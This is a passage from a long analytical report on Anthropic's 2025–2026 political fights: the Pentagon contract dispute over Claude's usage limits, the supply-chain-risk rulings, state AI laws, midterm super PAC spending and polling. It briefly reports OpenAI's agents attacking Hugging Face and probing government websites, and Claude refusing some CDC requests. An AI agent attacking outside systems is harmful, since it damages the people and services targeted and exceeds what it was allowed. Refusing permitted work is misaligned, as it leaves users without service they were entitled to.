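For these critics, the sales pitch is Anthropic's reputation for caution, which attracts investors, employees and public trust. Most people who worry about AI catastrophe think the warnings are true, and would fault Anthropic for ignoring them. The center also means something different from Sacks by "self-serving regulation". Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too heavy for its competitors, while the center thinks it wants rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its own plans. Exame's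 *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) cites Anthropic's positions on SB 1047 and SB 53 as signs that its record is more complicated than this.

The unusual list of signatories includes Nate Soares, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of the accelerationist movement, which wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, says the signatories disagree about almost everything except the contradiction between what Anthropic says about safety and its race for more powerful systems. Their agreement on this point makes the contradiction harder to dismiss, but they could not have agreed on what Anthropic should do about it, and the statement does not ask investors for anything specific.

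Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on the open models that Anthropic's proposals might restrict. But Hendrycks says that some organizations agreed in private and didn't sign because they feared losing relationships or funding. The center calls Anthropic's leaders "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety work. This is an exaggeration, since other philanthropists have paid for much of it. However, some of those philanthropists invested in Anthropic, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so researchers who hope for that money have a reason not to criticize the company.

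Karpf believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. His best example is the proposal for outside evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that to eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, he thinks the money will come from people who have also invested in Anthropic.

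Anthropic has already fallen somewhat short on this promise. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that the labs let evaluators in but don't give them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide. He also complains that Amodei "feels obligated to open with stories about AI's great potential", but thinks Amodei has no choice, because Anthropic's strategy assumes that competent companies can make the risks acceptable. If he is right, the optimism matters more to the business than the fear does, because Anthropic could survive if its warnings turned out to be exaggerated but would have no reason to exist if nobody could build AI safely.

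### Rivals who agreed

Sacks's accusation implies that Anthropic gains from its proposals at its competitors' expense, but some of those competitors supported them. Altman and Elon Musk both wrote on X that they agreed with Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Musk had sided with Sacks against Anthropic's defenders less than a year before. Demis Hassabis was also a supporter, if Sacks was right in August that he was behind the idea of an industry regulator.

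These endorsements are hard to reconcile with the idea that only Anthropic would gain, but they do not rule out regulatory capture, because Stigler's theory is about whole industries. The frontier labs could all benefit from rules that newcomers cannot afford, and Andreessen predicted such a "cartel" in 2023. Competitors also have their own reasons to want a slowdown. A company that is behind gains when the leader has to wait, and OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, could repair its safeguards without losing ground if everyone slowed down.

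Agreeing on X also doesn't commit anyone to act. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried about losing control of AI, but said his company was pursuing recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

The American Conservative reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter in July 2026 supporting a permissive policy on open-weight models, and that Anthropic refused. The column attributes the refusal to a wish to control the technology. But OpenAI and Google signed even though they also make their money from closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones. A commercial interest that all three companies share cannot by itself explain why only Anthropic refused.

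By November, competitors were attacking Amodei's promises as well as his warnings, arguing that many people would not want the good future he described. Altman said it would be a terrible sales pitch to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for living like a pampered labrador, with machines in charge of their future. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will. He accused some AI executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He did not address his earlier remarks, including a prediction in late 2024 that AI systems would one day give orders to people.

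## Did the answer win over the Trump administration?

Amodei aimed his October 2025 statement largely at an administration that buys AI, controls its export and can help or block a national standard. The statement does not seem to have won that administration over. In February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On November 20, 2026, he told reporters that he had "a lot of respect for Dario", according to NDTV Profit's *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'* (2026), but the same day a senior Pentagon official said on television that the company was a risk to the military's supply chain.

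### Amodei in Washington, December 2025

Sacks distrusted Anthropic partly because of its staff. According to a Wall Street Journal profile summarized by Crouse (2025) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*, he took the hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that Anthropic would not go along with his agenda. Amodei told the Journal that the company's aims had nothing to do with "woke" or opposition to it. Crouse noted that Huang and Musk had missed Trump's September dinner too, so Amodei's absence was weaker evidence of hostility than some reporters assumed.

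On December 4, Amodei met administration officials and a group of senators from both parties. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that they discussed AI policy and export controls. As in October, the company stressed where it agreed with Trump, this time on the importance of America and its democratic allies "winning the AI race". A spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive", a common company description of such meetings.

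Huang was also talking to Trump and Republican lawmakers that week. Jones noted that Nvidia had recently won permission to sell its H20 chip to China again, in return for giving the US government 15% of the revenue. The administration was moving away from Amodei's position on export controls while he was in Washington to argue for it.

### Two limits on Claude

Anthropic also met with Pentagon officials about its contract on December 4, and this meeting turned out to matter more. In his October statement, Amodei had cited the company's $200 million Pentagon agreement as proof that Anthropic worked well with the government, but the agreement was already in trouble. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's lawyers later wrote that the Pentagon had insisted since September on using Claude for "all lawful uses".

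The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

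Amodei explained both limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make decisions about killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

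The Pentagon had a serious objection to a supplier adding its own rules when Congress and the courts already decide what the military may lawfully do. Michael said that at the December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presented this as flexibility, but Michael saw it as an "approval role" in military operations, and a commander in the middle of an attack would have had good reason to agree.

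However, the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon had also worked under the same two restrictions for about two years before Hegseth's policy changed. During that time, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei's essay on AI's risks, published on January 26 during the negotiations, called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". The Pentagon later included it in the file it gave the court to justify its actions.

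On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. On February 26, Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

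### The order to stop using Claude

Trump announced the punishment on his social network at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "defective altruism" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. He declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every military contractor from doing any business with it.

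The law Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government normally uses the label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

Trump and Hegseth used language much like that of the critics Amodei had answered in October. Sacks had called Anthropic's agenda woke and attacked effective altruism, and Huang had accused Amodei of wanting control. The October statement had not persuaded Trump that Anthropic was politically neutral. But neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned SB 53 or state AI laws, and Hegseth's complaint was about who commands the military, so it is hard to treat the sanctions as a continuation of the dispute over regulatory capture.

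Agencies obeyed within hours, including some with no military role. The Federal Housing Finance Agency dropped Claude, and a State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Yet on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Amodei wrote publicly on March 5 that the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers would be unaffected. In court, however, the company estimated that the sanctions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 and said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. These claims are compatible if Amodei meant only the formal label, which covered work for the Pentagon, and the company's lawyers were including the effects of Trump's and Hegseth's much wider bans.

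Refusing may also have won Anthropic some customers. In an April order, the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2026) cited evidence of a financial benefit, including Amodei's remark to employees that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Claude was second in the app store. This gives some support to the view that Anthropic's principles are good marketing. But the company could not have known beforehand that the publicity would outweigh the loss of federal business, and Hegseth had told Amodei in person how severe the punishment would be.

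### Two courts, two explanations

Anthropic sued on March 9. Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The judges disagreed about why the government had acted.

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it. Michael had written the government's entire justification, a four-page memo, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The memo argued that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the company had no technical means of doing so, and the government eventually dropped that argument.

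On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label, two to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its limits by training them into the model, so officials could reasonably fear that a system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He pointed out that Claude's restrictions had already blocked some requests from government users.

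Lin had considered one such incident, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The majority's worry about unpredictable software should apply just as much to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

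Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and that it did not cover an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. She warned that any contractor would now have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the label.

By late November, the four measures stood as follows.

| Measure | What it barred | Where it stood |
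|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal use of Anthropic's technology | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Any business between Anthropic and a military contractor | The government disowned it in court, and Lin ruled it unlawful |
| First supply chain label | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Second supply chain label, under a 2018 procurement law | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

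The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend told clients they could do business with both Anthropic and the military, as long as they kept Claude out of the military work the second label covered. On November 18, the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit to deny a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive.

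The two explanations are easier to reconcile than the two rulings. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from it, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. But the refusal does not explain why the housing agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that made boots for the army could not use it to write advertisements. Anger at Anthropic's public criticism explains much better why the punishment was so broad. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower measure, so its judges did not have to explain the rest of the punishment.

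### Mythos changes the conversation

On April 7, less than six weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials for what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks about working together. Around the same time, reporters wrote that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying it.

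The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so an arm of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat was using the company's most powerful model. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software weaknesses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That distinction is reasonable for a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms, but it makes much less sense for one who fears sabotage, because that buyer would be trusting a suspected saboteur to search the government's own systems for holes.

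Mythos also led to new conflict with the administration, which imposed sweeping export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June. The company suspended Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days. *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the restrictions had surprised analysts and technology experts. After weeks of dispute, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

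It is difficult to say whether this was a punishment, though the February order gave people good reason to suspect it was. But Anthropic had said publicly that a model like Mythos was too dangerous to release freely, so it could hardly claim that officials had no reason to be concerned. Those warnings may have worked against the company, since officials could cite them to justify restricting the models whether they believed the warnings or simply resented Anthropic.

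### "They've done what we asked"

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown did much of the work of ending the June dispute. In *Lutnick*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that personality differences had worsened the conflict, and that Brown had held several conversations with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers export controls, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

On September 1, an interviewer asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he answered. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." At a G20 meeting in North Carolina the next day, Brown praised a post in which Trump had defended data centers, and Lutnick introduced him to the ministers.

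He answered a question about Amodei by talking about the company, and he praised its obedience. Curi did not report what the administration had asked Anthropic to do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave up anything important. By then, Anthropic had also sent a different person to talk to the administration and satisfied Lutnick's requests, the government wanted to use Mythos, and Lin had ruled in the company's favor a few days earlier. Any of these could have helped, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

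The October reply is a weaker candidate than any of them. Brown, like Amodei in October, emphasized what the company and the president agreed on. But the worst four months of the relationship followed Amodei's reply, so the approach seems to have worked only once the government had its own reasons to reconcile.

Sacks had also left his White House post by mid-August, when The Indian Express described him as the former AI czar. He had served as a special government employee, a status that normally limits a person to 130 days of work a year, so he could have left without any quarrel over Anthropic. There is no sign that Amodei's reply played a part. His departure also does not explain the thaw very well, because Trump and Hegseth had ordered the harshest measures.

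### September 2026

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12. Two days later, Axios reported that Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But Trump met Amodei alone at the White House in late September, the day before he had lunch with other AI chief executives. A year earlier, his rejection of guardrails would have looked like the start of another attack on Anthropic.

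On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". He promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

In his November essay, Amodei likened the accord to Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, writing that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry." The comparison is partly right because both involve outsiders checking a company's work, but an auditor who reviews a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company. The accord also did not include government power to make every company comply, which was what Amodei most wanted from the government.

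Amodei's September essay may have contributed to the accord, which came 17 days later. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days before the essay. Altman and Musk then endorsed the essay. The White House could have wanted an agreement for any of these reasons, or because a voluntary accord is a good way to head off a law.

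The next day, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. If so, it cannot have been a response to Amodei's September essay. Because the inquiry covered the whole industry, it is also weak evidence that the administration was still singling out Anthropic.

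### How OpenAI, Google and Meta fared

Three things might explain how the administration treated Anthropic: the tone of the company's public statements, the two sides' policy disagreements, and events that neither side controlled. Comparing Anthropic with its competitors helps distinguish these explanations, though four companies make a small sample.

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI within hours of the sanctions on Anthropic. In a message to employees that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling the public "just straight up lies". He believed Anthropic was out of favor because it had not supported Trump, had supported regulation and had kept to its limits.

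The order of events suggests that only the last of these was decisive. Throughout 2025, Anthropic kept its distance from Trump and supported regulation, yet the Pentagon signed its agreement and civilian agencies adopted Claude. The trouble began when the company refused a term that Hegseth wanted in every contract. Amodei's harsh message cannot have caused the sanctions, because the press published it after Hegseth had applied the label. But it hurt Anthropic in April, when the D.C. Circuit cited his remark about lies as evidence that the relationship had broken down and refused to suspend the ban.

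Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the case in their personal capacities, as did 38 people working in AI who told Lin that the sanctions would discourage professional debate. People outside Anthropic shared its concern about military uses, but Anthropic stood out because its leaders were willing to lose the contract over it.

If the administration had been punishing companies for dangerous events, OpenAI should have been in serious trouble by autumn. OpenAI's agents had probed government websites, according to the Associated Press, in addition to the Hugging Face attack. The training pauses that followed were OpenAI's own decisions, and the government's best-known responses, the accord and the inquiry, applied to several companies.

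Google and Meta had no public fight with the administration on this scale, which fits the view that staying quiet helps. But they signed the same accord as Anthropic on the same day, even though Anthropic had been asking for much stricter regulation than they had. OpenAI was also asking for mandatory rules and suffered no punishment like the one in February. Amodei went from supporting a disclosure law in 2025 to demanding limits on the speed of progress in September 2026, yet his relations with the White House improved that summer. So neither his views on regulation nor the alarm in his essays can be the main reason for how officials treated him.

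The most convincing explanation depends on the period. In February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over a policy disagreement, and officials' anger at its public criticism made the punishment much broader. From April, the government's interest in Mythos gave it a reason to talk to a company it had just tried to cut off. Brown's success suggests that personal relations also mattered. The Business Times' *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, an opinion column, contrasts Huang, who treats Trump as an old friend, with Amodei, whose contacts with the president have been strained. It concludes that Anthropic may need to soften its principled approach, though Anthropic had already sent Brown to do something like that.

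### Language, contracts and policy

Some officials now speak of Anthropic very differently. Trump went from calling the company's people "nut jobs" to expressing "respect" in under nine months. But he said this while praising its record stock-market listing, and Lutnick attributed his trust to Anthropic's compliance. Neither said he had come to believe the company's warnings or to doubt the charge of regulatory capture.

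Michael hasn't softened. After the September ruling, he wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. On November 20 he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, because its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions go beyond the two limits in dispute. Anthropic offered to drop them during negotiations, but the negotiations failed, so they may still be in its terms. The timing annoyed even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who complained that the administration needed to coordinate its messages while Anthropic's shares were falling.

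Anthropic's access to the government is mixed. It lost the Pentagon agreement that Amodei had listed first among its services to the government. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities" or the things Anthropic refused to do. But CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Civilian agencies can use Claude again because Lin blocked the president's order, and security agencies sought out Mythos for its capabilities. Amodei's October list of services did not prevent any of the losses. It may have helped in small ways not visible outside the government, for example by giving friendly officials something to cite in an argument.

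The administration has moved least on policy. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, a proposal by the president's office summarized in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws. Congress has not enacted it. The Indian Express observed in August that since Mythos the administration had relied on ad hoc actions and had no settled AI policy. Officials had therefore become more willing to intervene, and the June restrictions were stronger than anything in SB 53, but officials were acting without the published tests and legal safeguards that Anthropic had proposed.

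Amodei explicitly welcomed only one step, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in late September after a state visit by President Xi Jinping. He had called for cooperation with China two weeks earlier, but governments usually negotiate such agreements for much longer, so his essay is unlikely to have led to the hotline.

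## Did the answer work with lawmakers and voters?

From July 2025 to December 2026, lawmakers mostly decided questions about AI the way Anthropic wanted. Congress refused to block state AI laws, and California and New York passed transparency laws that the company welcomed. Voters, meanwhile, grew warier of AI. Neither result is much evidence of how persuasive Amodei was, because many other people were pressing lawmakers for the same things, and voters had reasons to distrust AI that were unrelated to him.

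### Who defeated the moratorium

Anthropic lobbied against the ten-year moratorium, but other opponents had more influence over Republican senators. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it. So did 17 Republican governors, who did not want Washington to take powers away from their states. Child-safety groups and musicians also objected. Tennessee protects singers from AI imitations of their voices, and one of its senators, the Republican Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a five-year version, then abandoned the deal and proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium.

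The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium on July 1, 2025, makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost, and other senators may have done the same. Anthropic may have changed a few minds, but opposition from the governors and Blackburn is enough to explain the result.

### State laws

Anthropic's contribution is easier to see in California, where it was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53 before it passed. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. Anthropic's endorsement probably helped, because a governor who is afraid of driving an industry away can defend a law more easily if one of the industry's leaders supports it.

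But SB 53 drew on advice from experts whom Newsom had asked to study the subject after vetoing SB 1047, and Senator Wiener had rewritten the bill before Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic later hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the expert group's three leaders. Scholars of regulatory capture worry about this kind of movement between government and industry, but Cuéllar did not work for Anthropic at the time, so his hiring is not evidence that the company shaped the advice.

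In New York, both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final RAISE Act, so neither can claim much credit for it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) lists Illinois with California, New York, Colorado and Texas as the states whose laws will probably continue to set the standard companies have to meet.

A failed Utah bill is a useful test of Sacks's claim that Anthropic was bringing in AI regulation through Democratic states. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill much like SB 53, with the same computing threshold, $500 million revenue line for the heaviest duties, and 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. The bill would also have required companies with popular chatbots to publish plans for protecting children.

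The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Local issues may explain his victory, but supporting an AI law against the White House's wishes did not turn most Republican primary voters against him. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back. He says states acted because Congress had not, which is a simpler explanation of state AI laws than Sacks's.

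### Preemption after the moratorium

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In late 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defense bill, but gave up when members of both parties objected. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to draw up a list of burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states on the list.

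In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state laws. Fiefia, one of the signers, later called three years "a lifetime in AI."

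The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, is a narrower bill taken from that draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and of Fiefia's bill. States could still pass rules to protect minors.

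The best argument for preemption is that state laws can conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a Washington panel on December 1 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. He said small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from some states. But his example does not involve frontier safety laws, and the California, New York and Utah measures are similar enough that one safety plan could probably satisfy most of their requirements.

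Anthropic opposed preemption less consistently than the state lawmakers did, since its October 2026 draft bill would have overridden parts of California's law. Trahan announced in November that the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may now go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement.

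### The money

In the 2026 midterms, AI companies and their investors funded two competing networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to influence federal races.

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its largest donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It wanted a single national approach to AI regulation, and it copied Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties. It supported Democrats through one affiliate, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. A nonprofit arm could run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

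Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter oversight. Anthropic pledged $20 million to it on February 12, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Anthropic later gave more, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Some of the other donors were anonymous.

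NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The side asking for more regulation outspent the side asking for less. Elon Musk spent far more than either network, over $445 million. Critics who say Anthropic tries to influence politicians with frightening essays can now point to its political spending as well. Stigler expected firms that want favorable rules to finance politicians, and Anthropic was now doing that on a large scale, as were the investors who accused it of regulatory capture.

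Neither network spent much on arguing about AI in public. Leading the Future's strategy was to advertise on subjects voters cared about, such as immigration and the economy, without necessarily mentioning AI. The other network did much the same. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes an advertisement for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, a Republican whom Public First supported, that simply repeated Trump's praise for her. Anthropic was in effect funding politicians who might agree with it, and few voters would have learned from these advertisements what Amodei thinks about AI.

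### The races

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. The result gave members of Congress more reason to fear that supporting AI laws would bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

But Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. According to HR NEWS's summary of an Intercept analysis, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

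Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won in November, compared with 10 of the 17 whom Public First supported. Many of the 41 held safe seats and would have won without help. Leading the Future's network did badly in competitive races. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on her in the final weeks. Republicans in Montana and North Carolina also lost, after American Mission had spent more than $500,000 on each of them. In Florida, though, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz won a close race after Leading the Future had helped him in the primary.

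The winning candidates Public First backed include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the group gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Sacks could reasonably say that Anthropic is helping to elect the person who will write its rules. But Wiener's record does not suggest he will write them to suit Anthropic, which found the original SB 1047 too strict.

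A very strong year for Democrats also contributed a lot to the result. UA.News notes that Public First had more success backing Democrats than Republicans, several of whom lost. The pattern would have been similar even if its spending had made no difference in November. The spending probably mattered more in close primaries such as Representative Valerie Foushee's in North Carolina, which she narrowly won after Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting her.

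Campaign spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and says AI could "destroy our kids".

### What voters think

Most Americans want more caution about AI, but polls ask about it in very different ways. Pew Research Center has asked the same question about AI in daily life for years. The other questions below are harder to compare with it or with each other.

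| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Is your greater concern that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | About 3,100 adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
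| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | About two-thirds more harm |

The table paraphrases the questions. AP-NORC is a joint project of the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago.

Support for AI regulation is less partisan than the argument in Washington suggests. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026) reports that Pew found about half of both Republicans and Democrats more concerned than excited about AI. Blaze Media also cites more positive 2026 polling by Data for Progress, a progressive research group, in which about half the public viewed AI favorably.

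In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters, including 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans, said AI and data centers were crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. These numbers exaggerate how many people voted because of AI, since almost any worrying issue looks important when a pollster names it. The question also combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about electricity prices and one afraid of extinction could have given the same answer. In other polls, voters did not rank AI near the top of the issues deciding their votes. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that this was not "the AI election", except in some local races and ballot measures.

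The ballot measures are better evidence of opposition to data centers, because people were voting on an actual restriction. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to limit data center construction. But residents were probably already angry in the cities that held such votes, so we can't infer national opinion from the results.

### Did the warnings cause the backlash?

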